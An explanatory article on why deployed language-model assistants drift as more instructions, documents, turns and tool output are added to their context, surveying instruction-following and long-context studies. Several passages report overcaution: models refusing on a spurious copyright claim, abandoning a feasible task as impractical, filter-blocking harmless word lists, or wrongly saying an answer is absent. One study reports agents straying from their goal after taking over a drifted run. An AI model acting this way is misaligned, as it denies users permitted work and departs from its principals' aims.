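# Incremental deployment of AI systems: why results can drift as more information is added to a model's context

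## What a model is given to read, and what it means for its results to drift

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Businesses usually give it written instructions and documents, connect it to other software and let customers talk to it, and all of this reaches the model as text. The text a model reads before it produces its next output is its context. Incremental deployment means expanding such a system in steps. A recurring problem is that an assistant that worked well with a short context may answer differently, and sometimes worse, once the context has grown, even though the model hasn't changed.

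In an invented example, an online shop that sells kitchen appliances sets up a customer-service assistant with ten instructions. These include replying in the customer's language, asking for an order number before discussing an order, staying under 120 words, and never promising a refund. The assistant does well. Over the following months, the shop adds forty more instructions, most of them after a complaint, and a 300-page product manual. It also connects twelve tools, so that the assistant can do things like look up an order or book a courier. Customers find all this useful, and their conversations grow from three messages to thirty. Then a customer asks whether she can return a blender she has already opened. The assistant answered that question correctly in its first week, but now it mistakenly gives her the rule for warranty repairs.

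### What goes into the context

Before a model reads text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with a number. The model produces new tokens in the same form, and the software turns them back into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Developers also measure length in tokens. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including its reply. *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, a help page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, the shop's manual takes up some 120,000 tokens, about an eighth of the window, and all fifty instructions take up perhaps 2,000. Both fit easily, so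 a lack of space did not cause the assistant's error with the blender.

The shop's instructions go in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. The model also receives tool descriptions. A model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a request that other software carries out, and it needs a description of what it can request. Codex's tool for running commands has a name ("shell"), a line on what it does, and entries for the command, the working folder and the time limit. With twelve tools, the model usually reads all twelve descriptions, even when the customer only wants to know the opening hours. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the system prompt, every message, tool results, images, documents and tool definitions toward the limit, along with the reply in progress.

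The model retains nothing of the conversation between requests. Anthropic's developer interface is stateless by default, so the shop's software sends the full history again with each new message. By a customer's twentieth message, it has sent the first instruction twenty times. Codex works the same way, and Bolin concedes that the total data sent over a conversation therefore grows with the square of its length.

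Once it has tools, the assistant can work as an agent, which is a model that acts through tools and reads the results in a loop. Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is. The model writes a request to look up the order, and the shop's software runs the look-up and appends the record to the context. The model reads the whole context again, including the record, and writes a request for the courier's tracking data, which the software also appends. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the customer instead of another request. All of this is one turn, meaning one user message and the model's reply, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the history passes a set length, Codex performs compaction, replacing the conversation so far with a shorter version.

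A model that generates text in this way bases each new token on everything before it. Hugging Face's *Caching*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, gives the example of a 1,000th token, which requires information from the previous 999. Software stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, and providers reuse them across requests when the new context begins exactly as the old one did. This saves time and money but doesn't reduce what the model reads, and Anthropic points out that cached text still occupies the context window.

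For the shop, this means that any addition can affect the model's other answers. A programmer who adds a function to an ordinary program can usually list the other parts that call it, but there is no such list for an instruction about gift cards. The model reads that instruction along with everything else when it answers a question about blenders, so the instruction can shift that answer. Usually nobody would notice a difference, but the shop can't confirm this by reading the instruction and has to run the model and count how often its answers change.

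### What counts as drift

From here on, drift means a change in results caused by added context while the model stays the same. The model has parameters θ, the numbers set during training. Given a context c and a question x, it assigns a probability P<sub>θ</sub>(y | c, x) to every possible reply y. Adding material a changes the context to c + a, and drift is the difference between P<sub>θ</sub>(y | c, x) and P<sub>θ</sub>(y | c + a, x).

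Because these are probabilities, one changed reply proves little. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether a rise in a model's misbehaviour rate from 0.4% to 0.9% is a real change without knowing how much two runs of the unchanged model would differ. Kaplan's null test measures that difference by drawing two samples from the same model. The test was built for models whose parameters change, but it applies directly to models whose context changes. The shop could ask its blender question a hundred times with the ten instructions, then a hundred times more with the same ten. If the two counts of correct answers differ by three, then a gap of three after the forty additions is no evidence of drift.

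The definition also covers changes for better or worse. For example, an instruction to sign off with the shop's name should change every reply. The changes that matter for deployment are mostly those that affect something unrelated to the added information.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, define "context drift" as the gradual divergence of a model's outputs from the user's goal over the turns of a conversation. They note that others use "task drift" or "instruction drift" for much the same thing, and they reserve "alignment drift" for a departure from intended policies or values. At each turn, they measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model under test and a reference model, GPT-4.1, that is given the user's original goal. The definition above instead compares a model with its own behaviour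 on a shorter context, so a weak model could be far from GPT-4.1 at every turn without drifting in that sense.

Two other phenomena are also called drift. The older one, which machine learning has dealt with for decades, is a change in the outside data. For example, the shop might launch a line of air fryers, which changes the questions customers ask, or cut the return period from thirty days to fourteen, which makes a previously correct answer wrong. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists detecting such shifts between pre-deployment and post-deployment among the open difficulties of monitoring AI systems.

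The other is a change of model version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models the same 1,000 questions, each asking whether a number is prime. GPT-4 fell from 84.0% correct to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4, and it called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on a set that is half primes, regardless of the model's ability. Results also changed for a later model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025 and compared the results with those of an earlier test from August. It reports roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in August and about the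 reverse in October, under the same model name.

A developer who has kept the old context and a fixed set of questions can usually tell the three apart. If the old questions with the old context now give different results, beyond the noise of a null test, something has changed on the provider's side. If the results are the same, the developer then runs the same questions with the new context, and a difference there is drift in the sense used here. If both runs hold steady and customers are still getting bad answers, either the customers' questions or the right answers have changed. These categories can overlap because a customer's message is part of the context. When people begin pasting whole email threads into the chat, the data shift and the context grows at the same time.

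### Four ways a context grows

Each of the shop's additions lengthens the context, but each also requires the model to do something quite different, and researchers have built different experiments for them.

Forty more instructions take up little room, perhaps four pages, but they raise the instruction density, the number of separate instructions the model must satisfy in one output. A reply about the blender has to be short, in the right language, free of promises and correct about returns. Each new rule adds another requirement to meet or weigh against the others.

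The manual is the opposite case, since it adds 300 pages but hardly any demands. The customer's question and the sentence that answers it are unchanged, but far more text surrounds them. Most of that text is irrelevant to her. Some of it is a distractor, text that resembles the needed information but does not answer the question. A page on warranty claims for opened appliances, for example, may well have misled the assistant. The fall in reliability as a context gets longer is commonly called context rot. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) explains that it is hard to measure because in many tests a longer input is also a harder problem. In Graphwalks, for example, the model traces paths through a network, and lengthening the input means enlarging the network. Chroma therefore keeps the question and its answer fixed and varies only the text around them. The firm sells retrieval software, so it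 has a commercial interest in short contexts.

A long conversation can give a model the same facts as a single message but leave it with a different context. If the customer mentions in her fifth message that she bought the blender as a business, the context already contains the model's first four replies, including any guess it made before it knew. Experiments on turns keep the information the same and vary how it is spread across messages.

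A model also reads its own earlier work. An agent that handles a complicated return fills its context with look-ups, error messages and its own intermediate conclusions, and usually no person checks any of it first. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) shows how earlier work can lead a model astray in a simulated stock-trading task, where agents had the goal of maximising profit while messages pressed them toward other aims. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept to the goal when they started afresh, but they generally strayed from it when they took over a run in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had already strayed.

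In a real system, the four arrive together. A thirteenth tool brings a description, probably an instruction about when to use it, and results whenever the agent calls it. If the shop had released everything in one week and the blender answer had then gone wrong, nobody could have told which addition caused the error. An experiment can isolate the cause by changing one addition and keeping the rest constant, but this makes it less like the shop's system.

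### Two meanings of incremental deployment

Developers can avoid the problem of adding everything in one week by adding material to the context in stages. They might add ten of the forty instructions, run a test, and then add the next ten. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends a similar approach, in which developers first test a minimal prompt on the best model available and then add instructions and examples to deal with the failures they find.

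The phrase can also mean widening use step by step while the developer's own text stays the same. The shop might let 1% of its customers use the assistant before the rest, which software engineers call a staged rollout. It might also allow longer sessions, or let the assistant issue refunds where before it could only look up orders. These steps affect the context differently. Adding users brings stranger questions and exposes rare failures, but it does not lengthen any one conversation. A trial of 100 conversations has about a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 2,000. Allowing longer sessions lengthens the context even if nobody edits the developer's text. New permissions tend to come with new tools, and they make a wrong answer more harmful. NIST observes that even rigorously tested AI systems do not always perform in real use as smaller tests led people to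 expect.

The two kinds of step can easily be mismatched. A shop that added its instructions in careful batches, but tested each batch only on three-message conversations, doesn't know much about how the model will behave at message thirty.

People often add material to a model's context because the model needs it to answer. A model has no access to the shop's return period or the wattage of this year's blender until someone puts it in the context or gives the model a tool to fetch it. Anthropic qualifies its own advice by noting that a minimal prompt need not be short, and Chroma grants that a longer context lets a model take in more information and give better-informed answers. The question is therefore when an addition does more harm than good, and the harm and the good may fall on different customers. The manual is very useful to someone asking how to descale a kettle, but someone asking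 about a refund gets only whatever loss of reliability it causes. The forty instructions are harder to judge, because the shop had a reason for each one and the model has to process them all before it answers anybody.

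## Experiments that add more instructions

Experiments on instruction density count how many of its instructions a model follows, which nobody at the shop did for the assistant's fifty. Researchers give a model one task, lengthen the list of instructions that comes with it, and use a program to check the output.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues at the company Distyl AI (2025) took this furthest in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, with a test named IFScale. The model writes a business report, and each instruction tells it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The researchers drew 500 words from the annual reports of American companies. They tested 20 models on lists of 10, 20 and so on up to 500 words, with five runs at each length.

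When asked to include ten words, every model scored above 90%. With 500 words, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it included only 68.9% and left out or altered about 155. OpenAI's o3 included 62.8%, and its older GPT-4o included 15.4%.

Accuracy declined in three patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason at length before they answer, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, after which their scores fell and varied more from run to run. GPT-4.1 declined at a fairly steady rate, from 95.4% at 100 words to 74.0% at 250 and 48.9% at 500. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost most of its accuracy early, dropping from 98.0% at ten words to 43.4% at 100 and 8.5% at 500. A sudden fall after a long plateau is hard to predict when adding instructions in batches. A developer who tested o3 at 50, 100 and 250 words would have seen scores of 99.6%, 98.2% and 97.8%, and could not have predicted the drop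 by 500 from them.

The order of the list also mattered, but only for lists of medium length. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared the error rate in the last third of each list with the rate in the first third. The two rates were almost the same for short lists. In lists of around 150 to 200 words, most models missed later words noticeably more often than earlier ones. Above 300 words, the gap shrank again because the models missed words throughout the list. Putting the most important instructions first may therefore help, but it helps less when the list is very long.

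When models failed, they mostly left a word out instead of using a near variant like "accountable". With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for each one it altered. Another model graded the reports and found that most models' reports stayed coherent, so a reader without the list would probably not notice that anything was missing.

### The same test on newer models

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun of IFScale. Arize sells software for testing and monitoring AI systems, and the article recommends that software. The firm first retested three of the original models that were still available. Their scores were within 3 percentage points of the original results on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words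 to find a limit.

The decline now began anywhere from about 750 words to more than 9,000, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro started omitting words at around 750 and missed nearly half by 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, though it dipped once, at 4,000. The turning points are approximate because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, some while still tuning the test, but the roughly tenfold improvement in a year is too large to be explained by the small number of runs.

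Some of the newer models also failed in ways that were rare in the original test. Claude Opus 4.7 often returned an error instead of a report, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words like "anthrax" and "cyanide", which were more likely to appear in longer lists. Past 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on internal reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally started a report, then stopped and apologised, saying the request was impractical. A developer who had planned only for a gradual loss of accuracy would not have been checking for these failures.

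Including a word is also an easy instruction to follow. The model can do it anywhere in the report, and nothing it writes later can undo it. By contrast, the shop's 120-word limit depends on the whole reply, and the model could break the rule against promising refunds in any sentence. Arize concedes that its result doesn't prove that models will follow every kind of instruction in a long list, though it is evidence that such lists are workable.

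### Following each instruction and following all of them

IFScale scores the share of instructions that a model follows. A business often needs something stricter, namely a reply that breaks none of them. If a model follows each of n instructions with probability p, and a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, then the probability that it follows all of them is

P(all) = p<sup>n</sup>.

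If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time, it follows all of them 90% of the time when there are 10, 61% when there are 50, 37% when there are 100 and 13% when there are 200. So if all the shop's instructions applied to every reply, going from ten to fifty would raise the share of replies with at least one fault from 10% to 39%, even though the model followed each instruction as reliably as before. To follow all fifty instructions 90% of the time, the model would have to follow each one about 99.8% of the time.

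An instruction about gift cards can't fail in a reply about blenders, so n should count only the instructions that apply to a given reply. The shop's risk is therefore lower than the arithmetic suggests. It is highest for complicated requests, where many instructions apply at once.

GPT-4.1 scored 95.4% on IFScale with 100 words. By the same arithmetic, it would include all 100 words in a report less than 1% of the time if each word's inclusion were independent of the others. GPT-5.5 scored 99% with 5,000 words, which still leaves about fifty words out of each report.

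### Predicting the decline

The formula assumes that p stays the same as the list grows and that failures are independent. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) collected data relevant to both assumptions. They built two tests that keep the task the same while adding instructions, and they left out instructions that contradict one another. In ManyIFEval, the model does one of 216 writing tasks with one to ten instructions about things like length, keywords and punctuation. In StyleMBPP, it solves one of 500 short programming problems with one to six coding style rules. Programs check whether the model followed each instruction.

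All ten models tested got worse as instructions were added. On StyleMBPP, the share of programs that worked correctly held fairly steady, so the decline was in following the style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed a maximum line length 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside five others, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%.

A developer who tests each instruction on its own would therefore get a badly wrong forecast. When Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates of instructions tested in isolation, their prediction of how often the model would follow all ten was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they multiplied the rates measured for the same instructions alongside nine others, the error was 2 points. An instruction's success rate thus changes when others are added, but treating the instructions as independent works quite well if the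 rates are measured with all ten present. Measuring those rates requires running the full list, though, and by then the developer can simply count how often the model follows every instruction.

Extrapolating from shorter lists is more useful, within limits. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability, with the number of instructions as its only input. It predicted the result for ten instructions with an error of 3 points after training on lists of up to nine, and 15 points after training on lists of up to five. This favours adding instructions in small steps, since a forecast for the next instruction or two is much more accurate than a forecast for twice as many.

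In the same study, using a model as the judge hid the problem. A program passed 21.3% of the replies to prompts with ten instructions, whereas GPT-4o passed 65.7%.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a harder test on newer models. Constraint Saturation Evaluation combines up to 12 instructions from 36 kinds and again has programs check the results. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters and with several required words. Across 15 models, the average success rate for a single instruction among k closely followed

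72.0% × 0.922<sup>k−1</sup>.

Each added instruction thus cut the rate at which models followed any given instruction to about 92% of what it had been. Vasileva fitted this curve on one to eight instructions, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve within 0.2 points. At eight instructions, models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below a 50% rate of following every instruction when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

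Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. Within a given model and list length, the average correlation between two instructions' failures was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The pooled figures seem to contradict this, because 41% multiplied by itself eight times is less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%. The likely reason is that 41% is an average over very unequal models, and a few strong ones account for most of the full successes. The curve also averages over these differences. With each added instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 97.7% of its previous success rate and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 72.1%, so a developer can't rely on the average for a particular model.

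Compliance with instructions about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, fell twice as fast as compliance with instructions about vocabulary. A ban on a particular word kept 89% of its original success rate even in lists of eight or more instructions. Vasileva found that asking the model to plan first made no difference. Having it check its own work, or taking the best of five attempts, moved the 50% point by only one or two instructions.

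GPT-5.5 thus included nearly all of 5,000 words in Arize's test but failed more than half the time to satisfy seven of Vasileva's instructions together. Part of the gap arises because Arize's test scored each instruction separately and Vasileva's scored the whole list, and the rest because the instructions differ in difficulty. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that counts of different kinds of instruction aren't comparable for this reason, and proposes a standard unit, a rule to replace one word with another in meaningless text. By this measure, GPT-4o mini can follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy. When the text is packed as densely as possible with words to replace, the figure halves to 18 or 19. In IFScale, the same model scored 94% with only ten words to include. A rule of thumb like "no more than 150 instructions", which circulated among developers after IFScale,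 is therefore a poor guide to prompts that contain other kinds of instruction.

Real prompts mix different kinds of requirements. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications. They average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. According to Kutomanov's review, the best model tested met every requirement in fewer than 30% of the instructions.

### When instructions conflict

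If a model follows each of fifty instructions 99% of the time, the share of replies that satisfy all fifty can range from 50% to 99%. It is 50% if every failure falls in a different reply, and 99% if all the failures fall in the same 1% of replies. Assuming that failures are independent is convenient and gives a share between these extremes.

Vasileva found some clustering of this second kind. When a model wrote the wrong number of sentences, it failed every instruction that depended on the sentence count. Clustering was far stronger in a visual version of the test, where models had to pick out objects in a scene. Vasileva describes that version in an earlier abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML. The correlation between failures was 0.89, because a model that misread the scene got nearly everything wrong. Multiplying the separate success rates would underestimate how often such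 a model gets everything right.

Conflict between instructions has the opposite effect, and can reduce the rate at which the assistant follows all of them to zero. Suppose that one of the shop's instructions limits replies to 120 words, and another, added after a complaint, requires the full returns policy whenever a customer mentions a return. If the policy is 150 words long, the assistant can follow either instruction perfectly when that instruction is tested alone, but it can't follow both when a customer mentions a return. Multiplying the two perfect scores would wrongly predict that it always follows both.

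Such clashes increase faster than the number of instructions, because each new instruction can clash with every existing one. Ten instructions make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. If one pair in 200 conflicts, a list of ten probably contains no conflict, while a list of fifty contains about six. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, studied lists of up to ten instructions at IBM and found that growing tension between instructions was an important reason for the decline. They built a tool that scores the conflict in a prompt, so developers can see a new instruction's likely effect before relying on it. They also devised a method that works on a reply after the model has written it, which raised the rate of instruction following by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

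When instructions contradict each other, a model may resolve the conflict differently from how the developer would have. Vasileva included 444 prompts whose instructions no text could satisfy, such as a ban on the letter "e" combined with a requirement to use the word "telephone". Models tended to include the required word and break the ban. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement for numbers that add up to a given sum, they tended to follow the ban.

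One troublesome instruction can also dominate the score for the whole list. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about length, wording and layout. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that obeyed them all. Reformatting the list, or moving it from the system prompt to the user's message, did not change this. A model can score zero because it follows every rule a little unreliably, or because it almost always breaks the same one. A developer needs the results for each rule to identify the cause and choose a remedy, since rewriting one bad rule is much easier than removing forty.

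### Instruction files for coding agents

The tests so far use artificial instructions, chosen because a program can check them. Coding agents are a more practical case. Many software projects now include a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. The agent typically reads this file at the start of every task. Two studies from early 2026 tested whether such files help, and their results appear to conflict.

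*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) mainly measured whether the agent solved the task. The researchers ran four combinations of agent and model, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen, on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 new tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted the tasks without a file and with one written by a model. On the smaller projects, each agent also attempted them with the developers' file. Hidden tests checked whether the agent's code worked.

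In the revised version of this study, machine-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the smaller ones, and developers' files raised it by 2.4%, but differences this small could easily arise by chance. The revised paper is therefore more cautious than people who cite the study as showing that machine-written files lower success, including McMillan (2026), whose *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* says the study found that they tend to. The evidence that machine-written files raised costs, by 20% to 23%, was clearer. The agents were following their instructions. For example, they used a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which cost money without solving more tasks.

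Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding*, measured time and tokens. They ran one agent, OpenAI's Codex, on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. Each change touched at most five files and 100 lines. With the file, the median time fell by 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median number of tokens the agent wrote fell by 16.6%. The median number of tokens it read rose slightly. The researchers inspected 50 outputs to check that the agent had made a serious attempt, but they didn't run tests on the code, so the study can't show whether the faster work was equally correct.

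The findings about success and speed are compatible, since a file could save time without changing whether the agent succeeds. But the studies disagree about effort. Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with developers' files, whereas Lulla and colleagues found savings with a coding version of the same model. The tasks came from different projects, and Lulla and colleagues kept only small changes and only files that described the project's structure and conventions. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither study tested this.

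Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to settle the question with two agents, 17 tasks and 288 scored runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With so few tasks, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect. Khatri estimates that it would miss even a true difference of 30 points more than 40% of the time. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because each used a different agent, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be easy or far too hard for another. The data support this difference between agents well, but it doesn't explain the disagreement, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude Code.

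One of Khatri's smaller observations shows how an instruction can help. A project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that file in its context, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. These figures come from only five tasks, so they are more an illustration than a result, but the warning gave the agent information it could otherwise get only by running the full set. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend leaving out machine-written files and writing down only the requirements that the project doesn't already make clear elsewhere.

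McMillan asked a narrower question, whether the rest of the instruction file makes an agent less likely to follow one particular instruction. The instruction was to begin every function, a self-contained block of code, with a short comment. Over 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, neither growing the file from 25 lines to 500 nor adding a second file that contradicted the instruction made a detectable difference to compliance. The second result is evidence against the idea that every conflict does damage. But the comment was very easy to write, and McMillan scored only that instruction. The odds of compliance did fall within a session, by about 5.6% for each further function the agent wrote.

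### Instructions that outlive the model they were written for

Developers usually add instructions to correct a fault in their current model. When a better model replaces it, the fault may disappear while the instruction stays. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic warned through its developer account that prompts written for earlier models were "often too prescriptive for Fable", and recommended reviewing old instructions and removing those the model did better without. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The announcement gives no supporting figures.

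This is consistent with Arize's finding that newer models can follow thousands of instructions, because a model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow outdated ones more reliably. Suppose the shop once told a weaker model to ask for an order number before discussing any order, because that model kept confusing customers' purchases. A newer model may keep asking for the number even when it can already see the order. Checks on prompt length and compliance would miss the problem, since the instruction takes up only about a dozen tokens and the model follows it every time. To detect it, the shop would have to run the same conversations with and without the instruction and compare how well the model answered customers' questions.

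## Experiments that add text while the question stays the same

Adding the shop's 300-page manual doesn't change the customer's question, so it should be easy to measure how much the manual worsens the answers by asking the question with and without it. In many tests, however, the problem also gets harder as the input gets longer, as Chroma pointed out.

The usual test is called needle in a haystack. Researchers hide one sentence, the needle, in a long document about other things, and ask a question that only this sentence answers. By 2025, leading models scored nearly 100%. Chroma objects that the needle usually shares key words with the question, so a model can find it by matching words. A variant called NoLiMa removes the shared words. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Scores on NoLiMa drop significantly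 as the text grows, but 72.4% of its questions also require outside knowledge, such as where the museum is.

An influential early experiment, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), varied where the needed information appeared in the input. Models used it best when it was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

### Chroma's experiments

In the summer of 2025, Chroma tested 18 models for *Context Rot*, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used two haystacks, essays by the investor Paul Graham and scientific papers, and tested each needle at eight input lengths and 11 positions. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 experiment.

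Chroma first varied how directly the needle answered the question. For each haystack, the researchers wrote one question and eight needles that answered it, and used software to score how close in meaning each needle was to the question. In short inputs, the better models found the answer even when the match was loose. As the input grew, accuracy fell, and more quickly for the loose matches. The models had handled the same needles in a short text, so the added text must have caused the decline. This matters to the shop because customers rarely use a manual's wording. For example, a customer who says she has "already opened" her blender may need a sentence about "unsealed small appliances".

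The next experiment added four distractors, sentences that nearly answered the question. The question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle was the advice to write every week. The distractors included the best advice from a professor and the worst advice from the classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others.

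When GPT models failed, they most often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer. Both count as errors in an accuracy score, but the shop should treat them differently, because a customer who hears that the assistant can't find the rule will probably ask someone else, whereas a customer who gets the warranty rule may act on it.

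Chroma then tested the effect of the haystack itself. Models found a needle on an unrelated topic more easily among the essays, but the topic made hardly any difference among the scientific papers, and Chroma acknowledges that two topics are too few to generalise from. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into a random order, although an out-of-place sentence should be easier to spot in an orderly essay. Chroma has no explanation for this. The results do show that text with no bearing on the answer can affect performance, and that even the arrangement of that text matters.

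The experiment closest to a deployed assistant used LongMemEval, a published set of questions about a user's past chats. Chroma asked 306 of these questions twice, once with the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human graders more than 99% of the time. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Letting a model reason before answering raised both scores but left a gap. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't contain the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although the history contained both.

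The full history is longer than the extract, includes distractors and forces the model to search, so this comparison can't show which of these three differences made the results worse. It also assumes that someone has already picked out the right 300 tokens. Software like Chroma's makes this selection, and it will sometimes choose the wrong passages. The firm has published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

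In the last experiment, models had to copy a text that consisted of one repeated word with a single odd one among them, such as "apples" in a long run of "apple". The texts ranged from 25 to 10,000 words, and every model did worse as they got longer. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of the time, once citing copyright over a text that was just "San Francisco" repeated with one "sf". Gemini models began to insert words that weren't in the text, typically once it reached about 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

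Copying is a less controlled test than the others because a longer text gives the model more to copy. The scoring partly corrects for this by counting errors relative to length, so a model with a steady error rate per word would score about the same at every length. Extra opportunities for error therefore do not fully explain the falling scores. However, some of the fall came from models that kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and one such failure ruins an entire copy.

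### Length without distraction

A model could perform worse on a longer text because it fails to find the right sentence, or because other text distracts it even when it finds the sentence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length hurts performance without either problem. They took short problems that most models solve well, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. In the main experiment, the evidence came first and in one piece, because *Lost in the Middle* had shown that a model easily finds information at the beginning.

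The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed values, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. The five models were GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model, Gemini 2.0 and two small models with openly available parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To check whether a model could find the evidence, the researchers asked it in a separate request to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only exact matches. With essays as filler and an input of 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percentage points. Much of the decline occurred by 7,000 tokens, when accuracy on the sums had fallen 59 points from 96% for Llama and 44 points from 68% for Mistral, while their recital accuracy had fallen by only 8 and 2 points. Neither model was near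 its context limit, which is 128,000 tokens for Llama and 32,000 for Mistral.

Du and colleagues then removed the distraction in stages, first replacing the essays with blank space, which carries almost no information. Scores generally fell less than they had with the essays, but with 30,000 blank tokens Llama's score still fell 48 points on the sums and Mistral's fell 30 on school mathematics. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 equals x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model correctly calculated that x2 was 100, but then answered that x3 couldn't be calculated without the value of x2.

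In a second version, the blanks came before the evidence, so the evidence was next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

The strictest version used masking. A model computes each new token by drawing on earlier ones, a process known as attention, and a mask makes it ignore chosen tokens. With all the filler masked, the model drew on the same evidence and question as in the short problem, but they stood up to 30,000 positions apart. Accuracy fell on every task:

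| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three values | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

These results are strong evidence that, in the two small models, neither failed searches nor distracting content explains the whole decline. But no version of the experiment isolates length completely. Masking hides the filler but leaves the evidence far from the question. Putting the evidence beside the question removes that distance, but the model still has to process 30,000 blanks, which is unlike most of what people write. So "length" here covers at least two things, the distance between the relevant tokens and the number of other tokens. Du and colleagues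 suspect that training leaves models with a positional bias.

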